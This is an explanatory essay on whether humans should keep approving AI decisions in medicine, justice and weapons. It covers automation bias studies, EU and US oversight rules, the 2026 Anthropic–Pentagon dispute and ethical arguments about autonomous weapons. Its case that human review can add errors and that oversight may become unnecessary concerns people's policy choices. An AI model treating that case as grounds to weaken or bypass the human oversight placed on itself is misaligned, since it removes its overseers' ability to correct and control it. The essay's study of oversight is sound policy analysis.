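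The study measured whether workers followed faulty scores, not whether fewer children came to harm. But it reveals a benefit of human review that most experiments miss because they test machines that are working normally. If a fault caused the machine in the earlier table to make 400 errors in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would cut them to 140. But when the machine is working normally and makes 50 errors, the reviewer adds 55. Having the reviewer decide every case would therefore reduce errors overall only if the machine were faulty more than about 17% of the time. Checking a sample of cases for signs of a fault might provide much of the protection with fewer reviews.

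### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The article also describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful when reading applications and performed worse than recruiters who knowingly used a weaker one.

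These results can be reconciled with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, because a reviewer can undervalue a machine's advice on average and still accept it in a particular case where it is wrong. Such a reviewer rejects some good advice and accepts some bad advice, and both weaken the safety check.

A recommendation can also influence people without giving them new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if things go wrong.

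It can be hard to tell automation bias from justified trust in ordinary use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that its alerts were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them carefully while their monthly workload nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is evidence against a large increase in serious errors, but a small increase could easily have gone undetected.

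### Loss of skill

People who rely on a machine may also become worse at the task it helps with. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

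Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall probably does not reflect a lack of training. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the difference. It also covered only a few months, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

If the finding holds, it weakens the case for relying on a human as a backup. Patients may still benefit while the software is running, because it can help doctors find more adenomas. But when it fails, doctors will be less able to find adenomas on their own than before. Regular practice without the software might preserve the skill, although patients examined during that practice would lose the software's help.

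### Arrangements that work better

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement correctly, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The choice would depend on the probability the AI gives, since its confident predictions are the most useful. The more recent analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is only an association, but it has some support from MASAI, a randomised trial in which software selected the mammograms that needed a second radiologist.

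Feedback may also help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of 74 told participants the correct answers. Human–AI combinations tended to do better than either partner alone when people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's reasoning (g = 0.30, with large uncertainty), but did clearly worse than the better partner when people received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see some outcomes to learn when to distrust the AI.

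This kind of feedback is easier to provide in a screening programme than in war, because later diagnoses reveal many of the missed cancers. Armed forces could use exercises with known answers, but people who learn to spot a machine's errors in an exercise may not recognise different ones in combat.

The timing of the machine's advice also seems to matter. In the health care studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. Pressure on reviewers seems to help less. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election more often followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, but the defendants' misconduct rates barely changed.

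Reviewers also need a task they can do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that other researchers have proposed for effective oversight. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade badly and to concentrate on borderline cases. The officers who described Lavender said they had about 20 seconds for each target.

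### Petrov and the USS Vincennes

People often cite two Cold War incidents in place of this evidence. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

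Petrov had the kind of knowledge that makes a human override useful, because he knew how a nuclear war would probably begin and the warning system lacked that information. He later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. Dismissing the warning was still reasonable at those odds if he believed that reporting a false attack could start a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union would keep many of its weapons even if he wrongly dismissed a real one.

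On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

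Defenders of a human requirement cite Petrov and critics cite the Vincennes, but each is a single override or error that people remember because of its outcome. Judging human review would also require counting the false alarms that officers believed and the real threats they dismissed. Petrov's case is especially hard to generalise from because no nuclear attack has ever followed such an alarm. A program that ignored every warning would therefore have a perfect record too, and a rule requiring confirmation from ground radar would also have rejected the alarm in his case.

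The Vincennes case shows that people can misread correct data, but it doesn't show that software alone would have done better. Aegis measured the airliner's course correctly, but to decide whether to fire, it would also have had to classify the aircraft and its intentions. Patriot software failed at that kind of classification in 2003, when it mistook a British jet for a missile. A navy could test crews under stress, software alone, and the two together on recorded radar tracks, including those of airliners and real attacks, and count how many of each they got wrong.

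## What do rules that require a human assume?

Few of the laws and policies that require a human are based on tests of this kind. Lawmakers and policymakers mostly assumed that a person in the right position would notice a machine's mistakes. Some rules also have other purposes, such as letting people object to a decision. Those purposes could remain even if humans no longer decided any better than machines.

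### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. An insurer's automatic refusal to pay for an operation might qualify.

A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their side and have a human step in. The human's job may therefore be to take part in the decision or only to review it after a complaint.

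The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay a clerk to approve every output without reading it. European data protection authorities have tried to close it by saying that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

When the European Commission worked on an earlier version of the rule in 1992, it worried that people would give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result and abdicate their responsibility. Yet the rule relies on the same people to resist this tendency, known as automation bias.

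The right to contest a decision would still be useful if machines judged as well as people, because even an accurate system can use incorrect information, such as another patient's test results. But a second system might correct that error as well as a person could. The case for a human reviewer would then depend on other reasons, such as a patient's wish to have a person listen.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

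The EU's AI Act describes the human's job in more detail. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that prioritises emergency calls or patients. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse its output
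- stop it safely.

Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts military systems.

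Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For health and safety, the reason for oversight is accuracy. If a system became so reliable that reviewers' changes mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones, requiring their approval in every case would increase the risks the article is meant to reduce. The article could accommodate this, because the oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A hospital might then have someone watch for breakdowns instead of checking every patient's result.

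Article 14 also assumes that awareness of automation bias protects people from it. The experiments with radiologists give little support for this, since even the experienced ones followed wrong suggestions.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

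The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgement did not require manual control. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

Much of the judgement the directive requires takes place before any battle. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. If developers change the algorithms, targets or setting so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval, the process starts again. Testers must show the weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within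 the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden attack, provided they fire only at objects, not at people. The Phalanx gun is an example when it is used to shoot down missiles.

The directive's stated aim is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, which is again a reason based on accuracy. If machines became better than people at avoiding such failures, officials could keep the phrase in the directive and still come to consider almost no human judgement appropriate.

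The directive also exempts systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to a person may escape its tests, even if the person approves nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that "weapon system" should include the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says nobody can agree on the definitions and argues for a more limited update.

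### Can people do what the rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills and official guidelines from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that 20 of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 does. Others go further. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition.

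Green found that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms seldom cite evidence that oversight works. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The requirement may also cause harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior employee who was supposed to catch the error.

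The judges whose overrides added errors fit Green's conclusion, but the child-welfare workers who resisted faulty scores are an exception. His evidence therefore shows that lawmakers should not assume people can oversee algorithms, and it does not settle whether the right people could do so under better conditions.

Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human check works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The Pentagon's senior review resembles this more than Article 22 does, since officials examine the system before anyone uses it. But the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and the public takes no part.

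### Why add a human?

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price disagree about how far to trust algorithms, and Crootof is more sceptical than Price. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they nevertheless agree that policymakers often carelessly add a human to algorithmic systems.

A policymaker might notice that software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, and so add a person to cover the weakness. "Humans in the Loop" calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". This is a mistake because the person's abilities change once they work with the machine. A doctor who is good at spotting unusual cases may stop looking for them after a year of reliable software. The combination can also create new problems, such as a reviewer who does not know when to take over.

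Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first decide what the human is for, and they list nine kinds of role. The last column of the table, which is not theirs, covers what would happen to each role if machines judged as well as people.

| Role | What the human does | If the judgement gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, bias and cases that the system does not fit | Needed only if the two together do better than the machine alone |
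| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down when it fails | Still needed, since accurate machines can break |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Needed if the system cannot give adequate reasons |
| Dignitary | Treats the person affected as a person | Does not depend on accuracy |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Does not depend on accuracy |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has represented human values | Does not depend on accuracy |
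| Friction | Slows the process down | Needed where speed is itself a danger |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that a machine could do | Does not depend on accuracy |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Needed as long as people want the help |

One person may be unable to fill several of these roles at once. An operator who has to slow an attack needs time, while one who has to save a ship when its defence system fails must act within seconds. A rule that requires only "a human" does not specify which of these operators an army should train.

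### Oversight that people have tested

Defenders of human oversight can reply that we can learn little about well-designed rules from badly designed ones. Crootof and colleagues themselves point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have treated people and machines as one system.

Some American safety rules specify the conditions in which a person can do the job. Nuclear plant operators need a licence and have to pass a test that includes simulated emergencies. The rules also set a minimum number of operators for each shift, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators made plants review the design of their control rooms. On the railways, the law limits how long train crews can work, because a tired driver may miss a signal.

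Airports test how well screeners spot threats during normal work. Software adds images of fictional guns and bombs to some X-rays of luggage, and supervisors can see how many each screener catches. A hospital or an army could plant known errors among a system's recommendations in the same way. A reviewer who caught 15 of 50 planted errors would have missed 70% of them.

This is a good but incomplete answer to Green, whose own proposal would allow oversight that passed such a test. A test with planted errors measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The test would also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject, which become the larger problem as the system improves. Well-designed oversight keeps people useful for longer, but if its only purpose is to reduce errors, it could still become unnecessary.

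### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argued in public about whether a human was still necessary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a memo on AI in January that apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

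The Pentagon also insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained his objections to both on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department).

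His two objections are of different kinds. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and greater accuracy would only make it more intrusive. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he wrote, today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist yet. But he also thought they "may prove critical" to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

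Of the reasons given in these disputes for requiring a human, this one is most clearly about accuracy, because Amodei described the conditions under which it would no longer apply. He did not say how reliable a system would have to be, or who should test it. His exception also allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to propose targets for people to approve. Claude was in use with the Maven targeting system when the war against Iran began two days later.

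The Pentagon argued mainly about who should decide. Amodei accepted that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions, but he would not supply a product he considered unsafe for this use. The government worried that a supplier able to withhold a tool could also constrain a commander in the middle of a war. That concern is serious, but it does not rebut the claim that the models make too many mistakes. Published tests could settle part of the disagreement, but the military has released very few.

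According to Amodei, officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. He called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. On 27 February Hegseth directed that the company receive the label, and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

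### The order to update the directive

On 5 June President Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use or change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the targets as companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

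The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. AI systems have to be reliable, robust, steerable and "controllable", which means someone can monitor what a system does and correct it. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. Trump did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep the phrase about human judgement.

The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new drone and robot headquarters, which should be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027.

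Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a June letter whether 90 days was enough time to study the dangers. He feared that American troops would die by friendly fire, and that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing an incident. An allied country might then restrict American bases or flights. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him crediting the existing directive with keeping autonomous weapons within geographical limits and ensuring that people can stop them. His objections also concern accuracy, and good test results could answer most of them.

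Members of Congress have also tried to put a requirement for human judgement into law. A Senate committee included one in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The House committee's draft, approved on the same day as Trump's order, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but would leave it more of the decisions. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the path to final passage as uncertain, and the Senate's clause does not appear to have become law by early December.

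A law would make a practical difference whether or not the judgement gap closed. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, which is its own policy, but only Congress could repeal a clause in the defence bill. With the clause in law, "any lawful use" would also exclude weapons that broke it.

### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members normally decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to start negotiating new rules.

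UN Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons "merciless" and urged work towards a legally binding agreement on them, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. American and Russian diplomats had argued for years that the existing law of war covers these weapons.

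The conference agreed to work on the text of an instrument for two more years instead of starting the treaty negotiations the majority wanted, and it did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 because Russia blocked formal negotiations. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

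The treaty proposals contain both kinds of reason. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Engineers could avoid that ban by building more predictable weapons. He also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter.

The Red Cross has proposed the same two bans since 2021. It would still allow autonomous weapons to attack some military objects, within limits on where, when and how long they operate, and with a human able to supervise and switch them off. Four days after the conference, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should take fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, in *ICRC president*). "Control" is a stronger word than the "judgment" in the American directive, because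 a commander can use judgement when launching a weapon and have no control over it an hour later.

### Permits to act without a human

Outside war, regulators have already stopped requiring a human for some decisions after developers offered evidence. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, which can cause blindness. It was the first device to give such a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

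The agency relied on a trial with 900 patients at ten ordinary clinics. The researchers compared the software's results with those of specialists who graded more detailed images of the same eyes. They had set minimum targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software achieved 87% sensitivity and about 91% specificity, and it could give a result for 96% of the patients.

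About 24% of the patients had the disease, so roughly one in four positive results would have been false. These errors do limited harm, because a positive result sends the patient to an eye doctor. A false negative is more dangerous, and the software's advice to repeat the test in a year is only a partial safeguard. Many patients with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination, which made the case for the software stronger than a comparison with specialists would suggest.

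In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state has an office that can suspend some rules while a company tests a product. The programme covered about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and left out riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers. A doctor had already chosen the drug, so the AI only had to decide whether the patient could safely keep taking it.

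The evidence for this was weaker. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but planning treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and doctors can be wrong. Utah therefore required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A check of that size would reveal frequent mistakes but could miss rare ones. A system that made a dangerous error in one of every 500 renewals would have a 61% chance of making none in the first 250.

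California allows driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a person at the wheel, then without one, and needs further permits before it can carry paying passengers. For driverless tests, it must also have a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police. Regulators required a human driver mostly for the sake of accuracy, so they could drop the requirement as the evidence improved.

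Regulators can also reinstate a requirement for a human driver after lifting it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car made by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later but still let the company test its cars with a person at the wheel.

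## What reasons for a human remain if machines are more accurate?

California's requirement for a human driver depended on accuracy, but some people would want a human in charge of life-and-death decisions even if the machine had the better record. To test their reasons, suppose that a machine makes fewer errors of every kind than people do, and that requiring a person to approve its decisions only makes the results worse, raising the number of wrongful deaths that a hospital or an army causes from 60 to 100. Defenders of the requirement would then need a reason that justifies the 40 additional deaths.

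### Dignity

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control should be banned even if they come to aim better than people and could save many lives. His argument covers fighters as well as civilians, because he holds that fighters keep their right to dignity even though they have lost their legal protection from attack. A machine doesn't understand what a life is worth, so in Heyns's view it reduces the person it kills to an object. The victim also loses any hope, however faint, that someone on the other side will show mercy.

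Heyns draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly forbids lethal force without a deliberate human decision. Commanders have no authority to kill without thinking about it, so they cannot delegate that authority to a machine.

Courts have sometimes put dignity ahead of saving the most lives. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns sees the same fault in autonomous weapons, since in both cases someone decides in advance, and in the abstract, that certain people may be killed. But the German ruling protected the passengers from an attack by their own government, whereas a ban on the more accurate weapon would leave civilians facing soldiers who kill more of them by mistake.

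The usual reply to Heyns is that bombs have no regard for their victims either, and that a frightened soldier may fire without a thought for the person he is shooting at. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, takes this reply seriously, although he wants a ban. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. If the robot does the killing, no human being relates to the victim in that way. But if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, like an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there.

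Sparrow therefore bases his case on what people think killing by robot expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead man, even though it causes him no suffering. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared conventions. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, and he interprets that hostility as a belief that such killing treats human beings "like vermin".

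But conventions can change. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that only a romantic would now call artillery disrespectful, and they expect people to get used to robots as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. The convention may not be universal even today. According to *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), China's submissions to the UN repeated almost every objection in a Red Cross report except the one about dignity. Amanda Sharkey (2018) agrees that autonomous weapons can violate dignity but says other weapons do too, and she advises opponents not to rely on this argument alone.

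The dignity objection is strongest for a fighter whom the law allows an army to kill, because identifying him correctly does not answer it. It is weaker for a civilian, whose interest in not dying is much greater than his interest in how he dies. Heyns's conditions are less strict than his language suggests. He thinks human programming combined with a real power to override the machine could be enough, without a fresh human decision before every shot. An army might meet these conditions and still let the machine choose most of its targets.

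### Responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a system adapts to its surroundings, nobody can fully predict what it will do, so nobody may be responsible for what it does. He called this a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who should stand trial. The designers built the aircraft to make its own choices, the commander did not control the choice it made, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

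Sparrow compared the aircraft to a child soldier, who understands too little to take full responsibility for killing. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Whoever gives a weapon to an agent that is not competent to use it is responsible for the results.

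Simpson and Müller then explain how engineers already divide responsibility. Suppose a bridge has to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood that it was never required to withstand, nobody is to blame. They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level".

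With some products, a single failure doesn't prove that the product is defective. A patient who hallucinates after taking a malaria drug may be the one in 1,000 whom regulators expected, so regulators have to look at the results for everyone who took it. Simpson and Müller think regulators could treat a weapon the same way and allow, say, one attack on a civilian for every 100 on fighters. Engineers would be responsible if the weapon exceeded that rate, commanders if they used it outside its approved conditions, and governments if they failed to test and regulate it.

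Nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths that the limit allowed. Simpson and Müller accept this provided that the weapon puts the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk is as low as technology can make it. They compare the weapon to a dam above a village. The dam may burst, but if it prevents floods that would probably have killed more people, the villagers are better off with it.

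Heyns worries that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. That can happen, but requiring an operator's approval may not prevent it. It is easy to identify the officer who approved a target, but hard to blame that officer fairly if they had only 20 seconds to check it. It would be better to name an official who must approve the weapon's tests and answer for them in public.

Fear of punishment may also make people more careful, but the figure of 100 deaths already includes any such benefit. That leaves the bereaved family's interest in having someone answer for the death. An investigation, compensation and an accountable official can serve much of that interest without the operator. Few families would have accepted a greater risk of losing a child in order to have someone to blame.

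### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubted that anyone could write moral judgement down as rules. They also argued that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every order and attacks only lawful targets, but most people would still rather send someone else. The philosophers think an autonomous weapon has a similar defect, because it does not kill for the reasons that justify the killing.

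The example is most convincing when everything else is equal. Suppose that the racist has better eyesight, so he kills 60 civilians by mistake where a well-meaning soldier would kill 100. Sending the well-meaning soldier improves the motives behind the killing, but 40 more people die, and they gain nothing from his better motives. A racist's motives also suggest that he may behave badly when nobody is watching, whereas we have assumed that the machine's record is known.

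Motives matter to patients, who may want someone who cares about them to explain a diagnosis and sit with them afterwards, but that person does not have to make the diagnosis. If doctors and machines were equally accurate, a doctor's good motives could be a reason to choose the doctor. If the machine were more accurate, it is hard to see how those motives could outweigh a patient's survival.

### Reciprocity

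The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019, on grounds of equality between citizens, that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that the neighbour might one day serve on a jury in the juror's own trial. A machine will never stand trial, so it cannot meet this requirement, however accurate its verdicts are.

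In practice, people who judge are often unlikely to end up in the position of those they judge. A wealthy judge, for example, has little reason to expect a night in jail for lack of bail money. Reciprocity is still a good reason to use juries in criminal trials, particularly when the defendant faces execution, because the community is condemning one of its members. It matters little in a hospital, because a radiologist looking for a tumour is not passing judgement on the patient.

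Some writers similarly think that soldiers may kill only while they risk being killed. Simpson and Müller reject this view. It would also forbid killing by a drone pilot on another continent, so it is not a special reason to keep a human in charge of an autonomous weapon.

### A right to a human decision

These arguments could support a general legal right to have a human decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) considers such a right where a government gives people benefits or uses coercion against them. He opens with cases that make the right attractive. In one, an automated background check wrongly flagged a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused help with housing until "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

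Huq tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: better accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their side, the state's duty to consider each person individually, and harmful effects on society as a whole. He concludes that none supports a general right. He also rejects the common complaint that machines are uniquely mysterious, because nobody can inspect a judge's mind either.

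Huq points out that a machine never makes a decision alone, because people design the system, select its training data and label the examples. Those who demand a human are therefore asking for a person to be involved after the system has classified someone. They need to explain why a person is worth more at that point than the people involved earlier. Heyns gives one answer for war, that only someone present at the time can know the circumstances of the attack.

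Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, which would include protection for due process, privacy and equality. The woman in Arkansas could then challenge the system that had confused her with someone else, and a correction might help everyone it had misjudged. Individual appeals to a human can add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade people to raise their children's deservedly low grades.

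Preferring human judgement can lead to worse results, as it did in Flint, Michigan. The city had a machine-learning system that was very good at predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose which homes to check, and it found far fewer dangerous pipes for the same number of attempts.

Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, for which he would not use machines. Solove and Matsumi (2024) would probably apply that exception widely, because they think automation changes a decision about a person by favouring facts that are easy to count. The exception plainly covers whether four civilian deaths are too many to destroy a bridge and whether to continue painful treatment for a dying patient, but not whether a pipe contains lead. In the cases it covers,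 people cannot compare 100 deaths with 60 until they have agreed which deaths were wrongful.

### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. They object that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks every lawful target would have fired, but Orwell did not, partly because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him.

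Programmers could make a weapon spare half-dressed men, but they could not list every situation in which a soldier might have a change of heart. Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's openness to such changes, even when nobody can explain the decision. Heller replies, as he does to the Anzio example, that a spared enemy may go on to kill someone else.

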